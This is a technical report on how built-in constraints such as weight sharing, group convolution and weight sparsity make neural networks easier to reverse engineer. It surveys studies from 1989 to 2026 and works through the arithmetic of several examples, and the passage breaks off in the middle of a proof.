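# Weight sharing and other built-in constraints that make neural networks easier to reverse engineer

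## What reverse engineering a network involves and what a constraint could save

Reverse engineering a neural network means working out the algorithm it carries out from its trained weights and internal activity. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Most of its researchers analyse networks after training, which is known as post hoc interpretation. A smaller group changes a network's design or training rules so that there is less to work out. They force weights to be equal, reuse layers, swap one mathematical function for another, or set most connections to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this interpretability by design. The survey separates it from methods that force a network's predictions through a list of human concepts fixed in advance, because those methods constrain what the network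 represents, while interpretability by design constrains only its structure. This report covers both kinds of constraint.

### Weights and activations

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

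Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right token.

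*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.7 between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what each neuron represents.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Each token first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. If h is the stream at some point, one round of processing looks like this:

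h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value the head copies to the query's position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, applies an activation function and projects the result back.

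LayerNorm sits between these parts. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation, so the lists (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). This step has disrupted several interpretability experiments, because activity too weak to notice before LayerNorm can be at full strength after it.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve facing left" or "text in German". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) opens with the example of an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red.

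A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that perform a recognisable computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit with nine connections in a small model trained on Python code. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP neuron is active on any opening quote, and a second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to locate the opening quote, and the second's as a value to carry the type of quote forward to the end of the string.

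Many neurons are harder to interpret than these. Elhage and colleagues describe one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activity is a point on a plane, and three features to represent. Each feature can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which turns negative readings into zero. When one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero, so all three readings are correct. When two features are present together at that strength,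 each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together, but neither neuron represents a single feature.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two features could lie along the diagonals of the plane defined by two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Neel Nanda makes the same distinction in his glossary of the field, which the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Single neurons can also be useful to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks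 that researchers train to separate activations into features.

The architecture partly determines whether we should expect a single neuron to mean anything. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture singles out. ReLU creates one because it acts on each neuron separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the point is first rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise and then rotated back after ReLU, the result is (1, −1), so the choice of axes matters. The choice doesn't matter in the residual stream, setting LayerNorm aside, because one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that take their input from it, and get identical predictions. There is therefore more reason to expect meaning from an MLP neuron, though it is not guaranteed, than from a single number in the stream, where there is no special reason to expect it.

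### Tied weights and equivariance

Weight sharing, or tying weights, means forcing several connections in a network to use the same number. The oldest and most successful case is the convolution, a kind of layer for images. In a convolution, the weight between two neurons depends only on which features they detect and on their position relative to each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the rule as

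W[(x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)] = W[(x₁+Δx, y₁+Δy, a) → (x₂+Δx, y₂+Δy, b)]

where a and b are the two features and Δx and Δy are any shift across the image.

The rule makes the layer equivariant to shifts: moving the input moves the layer's activity in the same way. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the image, f the layer and g the shift. (Image borders, and layers that skip pixels, spoil this slightly.)

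Suppose a network detects left-facing curves in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, using a detector that covers a 5 by 5 patch. The patch fits in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions. Without weight sharing, the network needs a separate detector at each position, with 230,400 weights in total, and nothing ensures that training makes the copies alike. A convolution applies one detector with 25 weights at every position. Olah and colleagues compare repeated detectors to one function pasted many times through a program. Someone who notices the repetition has to understand the function only once. They credit convolution with much of what made systematic study of an image network plausible, whereas neuroscientists face tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature in a brain. Group convolution also shares weights across other transformations, such as quarter turns.

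### Fewer weights, fewer things to understand, less effort

The curve detector example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The number of free weights (those that training can set independently) fell from 230,400 to 25, and the number of distinct detectors to understand fell from 9,216 to one. The effort needed to understand a single detector did not change.

A network can also have fewer free weights without being easier to reverse engineer. For example, a network with ten inputs, three hidden neurons and three outputs has 10 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 39 weights. If each hidden neuron represents one feature, the analyst can study the features one neuron at a time. Removing a hidden neuron leaves 10 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 26 weights, a third fewer, but training could still represent all three features, as directions 120 degrees apart in the space of the remaining two neurons. Each feature would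 then take more effort to identify, because the analyst must first find its direction and then allow for interference from the other two.

Something similar happens in networks of realistic size. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) set 70 or 90 per cent of a trained image transformer's weights to zero, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted the circuits behind its decisions on 100 classes of image. The pruned circuits had roughly a third and a ninth as many weights as the original ones, respectively, but slightly more nodes, the individual activations that a reader has to interpret. The original circuits contained 15.0 per cent of all nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models contained between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more. Zhang compared only circuits that reproduced their own network's decisions equally well, because a circuit that is allowed more errors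 can always be smaller. The weights in this study were removed after training, and a network that has few connections throughout its training may organise itself differently.

The effort needed to understand one part of a network varies greatly. A person can form a first guess about what a neuron does in a minute or two, but Elhage and colleagues recount that another group needed two papers and seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of neurons detect curves. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. A constraint therefore saves no work if it halves the number of parts to understand but doubles the effort each one takes.

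### How researchers measure the work

The direct test would be to time the whole job on two rival designs. Researchers have mostly used cheaper stand-ins.

One is blinded human judgement. To test SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons readable, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons at random from each network and showed evaluators about 20 text snippets on which a given neuron fired strongly. The evaluators, who did not know which network the neuron came from, had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. The method is fast and guards against bias, but it covers only a neuron's strongest firings. A neuron that follows one rule when it fires strongly can respond to many unrelated things when it fires weakly. For this reason, the experimenters later grew pessimistic about the measure and judged it a poor guide for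 choosing architectures. Evaluators also applied different standards, with one passing about 20 per cent of the ordinary network's neurons and the other two about 40 per cent.

Circuit size can be measured without a human judge by counting edges, the nonzero weights that join nodes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as the quotation-mark task, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do each one to a fixed loss while every other node was frozen at its average activation. Their score is the geometric mean of the number of edges left, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. They call circuit size "only a proxy", since even a circuit with nine edges can be hard to understand.

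A more serious worry is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, ran a similar search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Although the nonsense circuit was larger, there was no reason for the network to contain it at all, so deleting thousands of nodes can evidently create a mechanism as well as expose one. Drori considers this a flaw in the search method and leaves open whether training with few weights is a good idea.

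The newest measure works one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a weight to zero, record where in a text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule that picks out those places. They then test the rule on fresh text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should bring back the lost performance (they call the fraction regained the recovery), and restoring it everywhere else should bring back little (the inverse). The score is

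score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight passes at 0.75, provided the rule applies to no more than half of the text. For one weight in a model of Python code, the rule was simply that the current word is "import" or "from". Its recovery was 100 per cent and its inverse zero.

The share of weights that pass can be compared across networks, but the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the text refers to a person would fail even if its role were simple. The pass rate changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the networks' ranking stayed the same.

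Barez and colleagues propose testing whether those who have an explanation predict the network's behaviour on new inputs better than those who do not, which is closer to what people want from an explanation. None of these three measures includes such a test, which is slow and expensive to run.

### How researchers state the cost

A readable network is easy to build if performance does not matter. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace any network with a linear regression. Anyone who claims that a constraint makes a network more interpretable should therefore also report how much accuracy the network loses, or how much extra compute is needed to avoid that loss.

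The simplest way to compare two networks' performance is by the difference in their loss on the same data. This number is precise but hard to judge, because few people know whether 0.01 nats is a lot. Loss is also an average, so a network can match another overall while doing worse at arithmetic or trivia. Careful studies therefore also test such skills separately.

Equivalent model size expresses a change in loss as a change in parameter count, which is a more familiar scale. If ordinary models with one and two billion parameters reach losses of 2.3 and 2.1 nats, and a constrained model with two billion reaches 2.3, the constrained model performs like an ordinary model half its size, or at 0.5×. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a 0.01-nat difference in loss corresponded to roughly 5 per cent of model size.

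Extra compute is the additional arithmetic needed to train and run a constrained network that performs as well as an ordinary one. It can be far more than the parameter count suggests, because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros barely speed them up. Gao and colleagues say their transformers, in which almost all weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability.

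## Tying weights by symmetry, from convolution to group convolution (1989–2018)

A convolution gives two connections the same weight when one is a shifted copy of the other. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used this rule in a network that recognised digits from American zip codes. Its first layer has four feature maps, each a 24 by 24 grid of neurons that share 25 weights and a bias (a constant added to each neuron's sum), so each map applies one detector at 576 positions. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, and it misclassified 3.4 per cent of the test images.

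Le Cun and colleagues tied the weights so that the network would generalise to images outside the training set. They argued that a fully connected network would have far too many parameters to do so. Later researchers who built symmetry into networks had much the same motive. They wanted networks that learn from fewer examples, and easier reverse engineering was at most a side effect.

Shifts are one kind of symmetry. Shawe-Taylor (1989), in *Building symmetries into feedforward networks*, showed how tied weights can keep a network's output the same under other rearrangements of its inputs. Minsky and Papert had proved a theorem of this kind for perceptrons, which have a single layer of trained weights, and Shawe-Taylor extended it to networks with several layers. The test case was a network that recognises when two graphs (sets of dots joined by lines) are the same apart from the labels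 on the dots.

### From shifts to any symmetry

A group is a set of transformations that includes the combination of any two of its members and the reverse of each one. Turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group with four members. To make a layer equivariant to a group, the designer ties its weights by the rule

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) for every transformation T in the group

where a is an input neuron, b is an output neuron, and T(a) is the neuron to which T moves a's activity. If T is a shift, this is the convolution rule.

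The rule follows from the definition of equivariance. Write the layer as y = Wx, and suppose that T rearranges the inputs by a matrix P and the outputs by a matrix Q. The equivariance condition f(g·x) = g·f(x) then becomes

WPx = QWx for every input x

This holds for every x only if WP = QW, or equivalently W = QWP⁻¹. Since Q and P⁻¹ only reorder the rows and columns of W, each weight must equal the weight in the place T moves it to. Finzi (2023), in *Understanding and Incorporating Mathematical Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, starts from this equation and obtains both ordinary convolution and the quarter-turn network described below as solutions. The result still holds with ReLU because ReLU applies the same function to every neuron, so rearranging the neurons before or after it gives the same output.

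*Position* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of network architectures, works through a small case with two pixels, two outputs, and a transformation that swaps the pixels. The swap turns the connection from pixel 1 to output 1 into the connection from pixel 2 to output 2, so these two share a weight w₁. The two crossing connections share a weight w₂. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, the input (5, 2) gives (17, 11), and the swapped input (2, 5) gives the swapped output (11, 17). For the outputs to stay the same after a swap, which is called invariance, each output must instead give both pixels equal weight.

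An orbit is a set of connections that the group's transformations turn into one another. The recipe therefore gives each orbit one free weight, and *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) still uses it in that form. Finzi proves that the designer needs to check only a few transformations from which all the others can be built. For shifts and quarter turns, these are one step sideways, one step down and one quarter turn. The group of moves of a Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ members, but six are enough.

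Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, proved that, conversely, the pattern of equal weights can determine a layer's symmetries. If different orbits have different weights and the activation function is strictly increasing, the layer is equivariant to exactly those rearrangements that leave this pattern unchanged. A reverse engineer can therefore work out such a layer's symmetries from its weights alone.

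### A network for quarter turns

Ordinary convolution isn't equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges stops responding when the image turns by 90 degrees, because those edges are now horizontal. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) introduced group convolution to deal with this. The simplest version in the paper combines shifts with quarter turns.

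The first layer applies four rotated copies of each filter. Suppose training produces a 3×3 filter for an edge that is bright on its right. Rotating the filter counterclockwise in quarter turns gives filters for edges that are bright above, on the left and below. Each copy produces a map of the image, called an orientation channel, numbered 0 to 3. Rotating the image a quarter turn counterclockwise rotates each map the same way and moves it to the next channel, with the map in channel 3 moving to channel 0.

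In symbols, the output of the first layer is

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y

where f is the image, ψ is the filter, and g is a shift combined with a turn. In an ordinary convolution, g is only a shift.

A later layer takes its input from all four orientation channels, so each of its filters has four 3×3 slices for every feature in the layer below. Consider a neuron that detects the top-left corner of a bright square. It needs an edge that is bright on its right (channel 0) just below the corner, and an edge that is bright below (channel 3) to the corner's right. Turning this arrangement counterclockwise should give a detector for the bottom-left corner. That corner has an edge that is bright above (channel 1) on its right, and an edge that is bright on its right (channel 0) above it. So each slice has turned by 90 degrees and also moved on by one channel. If F₀ to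 F₃ are the slices of the unrotated detector, the slice that connects input orientation s to output orientation r is

F₍s−r₎, rotated by r quarter turns

where the subtraction wraps around, so that −1 means 3. Rotating the slices without cycling the channels would put a vertical edge to the right of the corner, where the square has a horizontal one. This is an easy mistake to make. Olah and colleagues recall that in 2012 people got such sets of rotated and shifted features wrong on whiteboards.

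After the last convolution, the network keeps only the largest of the four orientation values at each position. The resulting map still rotates with the image, which is useful for tasks such as outlining an object. To give the whole image a single label, the network also pools over positions, which makes the label the same for all four rotations of the image. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses the same three kinds of layer.

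The network has to wait until the end to pool over orientations. If it discarded orientation after the first layer, the corner detector would receive only the information that some edge is below and some edge is to the right. Cohen and Welling tested a network that pools over rotations after every layer, and it made 3.21 per cent errors on rotated digits, compared with 2.28 per cent for the network that pools only at the end.

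### What the tying saves

Each filter set by training is called a template here, and its rotated versions are called copies. If two neighbouring layers each have 16 templates in four orientations, both have 64 neurons at every position. An ordinary 3×3 convolution between them has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. The tied layer has 16 × 64 × 9 = 9,216 free weights, and the number of templates to understand falls from 64 to 16.

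As with ordinary convolution, tying doesn't reduce the effort of analyzing each template. Each one still has 64 × 9 = 576 incoming weights, and it and its copies can still be polysemantic. The drop from 64 to 16 assumes that the ordinary layer's 64 neurons are all different. But ordinary image networks often learn rotated copies without built-in symmetry, and then tying mainly saves the analyst the work of finding the copies and checking how well they match.

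In practice, designers tended to use the saved weights to add neurons. Cohen and Welling's ordinary network for rotated digits had 20 neurons per position in each layer. To keep the number of free weights about the same, they gave the symmetric network 10 templates in four orientations, or 40 neurons per position. A 3×3 layer in the middle of either network has 3,600 free weights (20 × 20 × 9 or 10 × 40 × 9). The analyst of the symmetric network has half as many templates to understand, but the job is not half as big, because each template has 360 incoming weights instead of 180. The arithmetic quadruples, from 3,600 multiplications per position to 40 × 40 × 9 = 14,400, because the network has to apply each template in all four orientations.

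### Rotated copies or rotating vectors

The quarter-turn network stores an oriented feature in four neurons, one for each orientation. When the image turns, the neurons only exchange values. This arrangement, called the regular representation, lets each neuron keep a fixed meaning. For example, the neuron for edges that are bright above responds to such edges however the image is turned. The drawback is the number of neurons required, since 16 orientations need 16 neurons per template and, as Finzi points out, a continuous group of rotations would need infinitely many.

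A network can instead store the feature as a short vector. An edge of strength m facing in direction φ becomes the two numbers (m cos φ, m sin φ), which can represent any angle. When the image turns by θ, so does the vector. This is an irreducible representation, which means that no choice of axes splits the vector into smaller parts that transform independently. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, treat copies and vectors as two options within the framework of steerable networks, where the designer chooses how each block of neurons transforms. They note that networks for three-dimensional data often use irreducible representations.

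A change of axes converts one form into the other. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the values of the four copies. They contain the same information as these three quantities:

- the sum a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃
- the alternating sum a₀ − a₁ + a₂ − a₃
- the pair (a₀ − a₂, a₁ − a₃)

If only the first copy is active, at strength 1, the sum is 1, the alternating sum is 1 and the pair is (1, 0). After a quarter turn, only the second copy is active. The sum is still 1, the alternating sum has changed sign to −1, and the pair has turned by 90 degrees to (0, 1). This choice of axes makes no difference to the convolution itself, as Weiler and Cesa show, but it matters because of the activation function.

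ReLU suits copies but not vectors. It leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged, but when the image turns upside down the vector becomes (−1, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The network would detect the edge in one position and lose it in the other. Networks with vector features therefore use activation functions that change only a vector's length. One of them, norm-ReLU, subtracts a learned constant b from the length and keeps the direction:

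v → ReLU(|v| − b) · v/|v|

Another, called a gate, multiplies the whole vector by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes separately.

These functions do not single out any axes within the vector, so there is no reason to expect the first coordinate alone to mean anything, as in a transformer's residual stream. Researchers often study a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most, but doing this for one coordinate would mix up the feature's strength with its orientation. The analyst should instead treat the vector as a unit, with its length as the feature's strength and its angle as the orientation, measured from an arbitrary zero.

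This is still easier than interpreting the residual stream. The activation function acts on each vector separately, so the analyst can tell from the architecture which numbers belong together. Reading the weights takes one extra step, because the free parameters are multipliers for fixed wave-like patterns. Weiler and Cesa's software adds these patterns up into ordinary filters, which the analyst can store after training.

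### Early accuracy results

Cohen and Welling wanted to lower sample complexity, the number of examples a network needs to learn a task, and their experiments measured error rates. No one tested whether people found the symmetric networks easier to understand.

One of their datasets, rotated MNIST, consists of 62,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles, of which 10,000 are for training. Replacing ordinary convolutions with quarter-turn ones cut the error from 5.03 to 2.28 per cent with about the same number of free weights. The best earlier result was 3.98 per cent. On the other dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, a 44-layer network with quarter turns and mirror reflections had an error of 6.46 per cent, compared with 9.45 per cent for the ordinary version. The gap narrowed when training included randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs,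 with errors of 4.94 and 5.61 per cent. Objects in these photographs are usually upright, so the gain shows that a symmetry can help even when the data only partly has it.

The exact size of the CIFAR-10 gain is uncertain. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports a failed attempt to reproduce these numbers, with errors of 13.10 per cent for the ordinary network and 8.06 per cent for the symmetric one. Both errors are higher than the original figures, but the symmetric network's error is still clearly lower than the ordinary network's.

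Weiler and Cesa later compared 57 designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters, training each at least six times on 12,000 digits. For every design, including the ordinary one, they randomly transformed the training images in the same ways as the digits in the dataset. Some of their results are below.

| Built-in symmetry | How features are stored | Error on rotated digits (%) | Error on upright digits (%) |
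|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | Ordinary neurons | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 4 rotations | Copies | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 16 rotations | Copies | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| All rotations | Vectors, norm-ReLU | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| All rotations | Vectors, gated | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 16 rotations with reflections | Copies | 1.65 | 1.68 |

Adding orientations improved accuracy up to about 8 to 12. In this test, networks that store copies, which are easier to interpret, were also generally more accurate than those that store vectors.

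Too much symmetry hurt accuracy, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 and a network whose answer ignores rotation tends to confuse them. Weiler and Cesa therefore dropped the constraint partway through the network. With 16 rotations and reflections built into only the first five layers, the error on upright digits fell to 0.68 per cent, compared with 0.91 per cent for the ordinary network. This limits how much work a reverse engineer saves, because only the constrained layers are guaranteed to consist of rotated copies.

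The same approach worked on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it reduced a large network's error from 3.87 to 2.91 per cent with about the same number of parameters but more arithmetic. A narrower version that needed no more arithmetic than the original had an error of 3.28 per cent. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the error fell from 12.74 to 9.80 per cent. These datasets are all small, which is where a constraint that makes up for missing examples should help most. Researchers later tested whether the advantage lasts as models and datasets grow.

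## Symmetric families of neurons found in ordinary image networks (2020)

Group convolution forces a network to store each feature in several orientations, and ordinary networks often learn to do something similar. Olah and colleagues studied this in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. InceptionV1's design shares weights only across positions, but training also produced many "feature families", groups of neurons that detect rotated, resized, recoloured or mirrored versions of a single feature. The researchers found at least some of this structure in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

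The main example is a family of ten curve detectors in an early layer. At each position in an image, their activations form a list of ten numbers. If the detectors' preferred orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees around that position would move every number one place along the list, with the last number moving to the front. This matches the definition of equivariance, but nothing in the network's design makes it hold exactly.

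### Kinds of family

| Transformation | Example | Where such families appear |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curve and line detectors | Mostly early layers |
| Change of size | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Change of hue | Centre-surround detectors, which respond to one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Reflection | Detectors for dog snouts facing left or right | Middle layers |

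Different transformations can produce the same detector. A colour contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, for example purple on the left and green on the right. Replacing each hue with its opposite puts green on the left and purple on the right, and so does rotating the detector by 180 degrees. An analyst who treated hue and orientation as independent would therefore count each of these detectors twice.

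Other families don't fit the mathematical definition of equivariance. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs, and for human and dog versions of the same feature, but no simple operation on an image's pixels turns a short snout into a long one. A designer could not have built these families in with the tying rule, because the rule needs a precisely specified transformation. Some families are also missing copies.

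### Testing whether neurons form a family

Rotating images is a better test of whether neurons are rotated copies of each other than comparing the images that activate each one most, which may look similar even if the neurons detect different things. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, took photographs that activated one of the ten curve detectors, rotated them, and recorded how all ten responded. Each neuron responded most strongly around its own preferred orientation, and as its response faded, the next neuron's rose. This would be unlikely if the neurons detected different objects that merely contained curves. For example, many of the images that most strongly activated one of the neurons showed clocks, but if that neuron detected clocks, there would be no reason for its response to fade and the next neuron's to rise as the clock turned.

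The researchers also drew artificial curves, which let them vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons were sensitive to a curve's orientation but responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference.

These experiments also revealed irregularities. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. Very small changes to a drawn curve sometimes altered a neuron's activation sharply. The neurons are similar enough to study as a family, but they are not exact copies.

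### How the symmetry appears in the weights

Rotating images tests only how neurons behave. Olah and colleagues also looked for symmetry in the weights between neurons. They sorted circuits by whether the features at each end are equivariant or invariant (unchanged when the image rotates).

The simplest circuits build an equivariant family from invariant features. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Zoom In* that these detectors help the network find object boundaries, especially against blurred backgrounds. The detectors' main inputs are two combinations of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine detail and one for smoothness.

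In a simplified example, the left half of a patch has detail 1 and smoothness 0, and the right half has detail 0 and smoothness 1. A detector for detail on the left has weights of +1 for detail on the left and smoothness on the right, and −1 for smoothness on the left and detail on the right. Its weighted inputs add up to 2. If the patch is rotated by 180 degrees, they add up to −2, which ReLU turns into zero. A second detector with the same weights rotated by 180 degrees now gives 2. Every member of the family uses the same pattern of weights, rotated to its own orientation, so the analyst has to interpret the pattern only once.

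Other circuits combine an equivariant family into an invariant feature. For example, a neuron that detects a green spot on a purple background has positive weights from the matching colour contrast detector at each point around the spot's edge. The matching detector at the left edge responds to purple on the left and green on the right, while the one at the top edge responds to purple above green. When the image rotates, activations move between the contrast detectors but their total stays the same, so the spot detector's response doesn't change. The weights form the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. A similar arrangement turns curve detectors into circle detectors, and InceptionV1 repeats it at several sizes.

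In the third type of circuit, the input and output features are both equivariant. The ten curve detectors receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues examined four detectors from each layer, spaced 90 degrees apart, which gives 16 pairs, each connected by a 5×5 grid of weights. If the two detectors in a pair have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

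Up to rotation, each grid depends on the difference between the two orientations. An analyst who knows one grid for each difference can rotate it to get the others, so there are only four grids to understand instead of 16. This is approximately the rule that a quarter-turn group convolution enforces. Families of colour detectors follow a similar rule, in which the weight depends on how far apart two hues are on the colour wheel.

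These examples are tidier than most of the network. The researchers chose curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easy to see. The grids are also slightly simplified. InceptionV1 computes these connections in two steps with a ReLU between them, but the researchers multiplied the two steps' weights together and ignored the ReLU.

### How much work the symmetry saves

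Olah and colleagues' comparison with a function pasted many times through a program also holds for a feature family, if the analyst recognises the copies. Elhage and colleagues later wrote that symmetry can simplify vision circuits "by as much as 50×", but they do not explain what the number measures. It probably comes from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a study of how the ten curve detectors are built from earlier layers. That circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the factor of 50 appears to be an estimate of how much recognising the copies reduces the amount the analyst has to understand.

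If the weights between two families of ten rotated copies were perfectly symmetric, the number of separate weights would fall by a factor of ten. A curve is also symmetric about its own midline, which could save nearly another factor of two. If the factor of 50 refers to the reduction in separate weights, it must also include larger families or other symmetries in the earlier layers. However it was calculated, the figure describes a circuit close to the input, where rotated copies are most common. It is not an estimate for a whole network or a measurement of working time.

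The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, even though they had grasped the basics at first glance. Much of that time went into testing this one family in unusual depth, so we can't infer from it how long a routine analysis would take. Nobody timed the same analysis with and without using symmetry.

Better evidence that the analysis was correct comes from a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following their explanation of the curve circuit. Its artificial curve detectors responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

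### A network with rotations built in

If ordinary networks learn rotated copies of a feature, a network that is forced to have such copies might learn the same features. Olah and colleagues tested this by training a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons into families of 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation.

The network learned many of the families the researchers had found in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, parted fur and sharp curves that stick out. They treated this as a successful prediction. They had identified the families by looking at neurons, which always risks seeing patterns that aren't there, so it is reassuring that the same features appeared in a network whose neurons had been sorted into families in advance.

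The result is weak evidence about how much the constraint reduces accuracy, because the researchers made no effort to tune the network and its test accuracy was "abysmal". A well-tuned version might have been much more accurate, or might have learned different features in its later layers. They also didn't measure whether the network was easier to interpret. They compared its features with InceptionV1's by eye, in one layer, and did not reverse engineer its circuits.

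They were nevertheless optimistic about such designs, because built-in symmetry would remove two problems with the families that networks learn by themselves. First, someone has to find the learned families, which can take a lot of work. The team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 by hand, and regarded some of the resulting groups as little more than convenient categories. Second, the copies are inexact. One neuron may have slightly different connections or respond to an exception that the others ignore, and an analyst who studies only one member of the family will miss these differences.

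Olah and colleagues hoped that the right design could make early vision another ten times simpler to understand. They limited this hope to early vision because most features there seem to be equivariant to rotation, size, hue or some combination of these.

### Does a symmetric function need symmetric layers?

A network could conceivably treat an image and its mirror image the same way without containing any mirrored neurons. Each layer might be irregular, with later layers cancelling out the irregularities. An analyst would then know that the network's overall function was symmetric but find no families of neurons to make the analysis easier.

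Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that this cannot happen if the network's parameters are identifiable. Parameters are identifiable if the only other settings that compute the same function are trivial rewritings of them, such as swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights. Another trivial rewriting is possible with tanh, an S-shaped activation function for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

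Most networks can also contain surplus neurons, which either have no effect or duplicate other neurons. The theorem allows for these by requiring only that the parameters be weakly identifiable, which roughly means that they are identifiable once the surplus neurons are removed.

The proof is easiest to follow for a network whose output stays the same when the image is mirrored:

1. Replace every neuron in the first layer with its mirror image. For any image, the new network computes what the old one would have computed for the mirrored image, which is the same output.
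2. The old and new networks therefore compute the same function. Because the parameters are identifiable, the new first layer must be a rearrangement of the old one, possibly with some signs reversed.
3. The mirror image of every neuron in the first layer must therefore already have been there.

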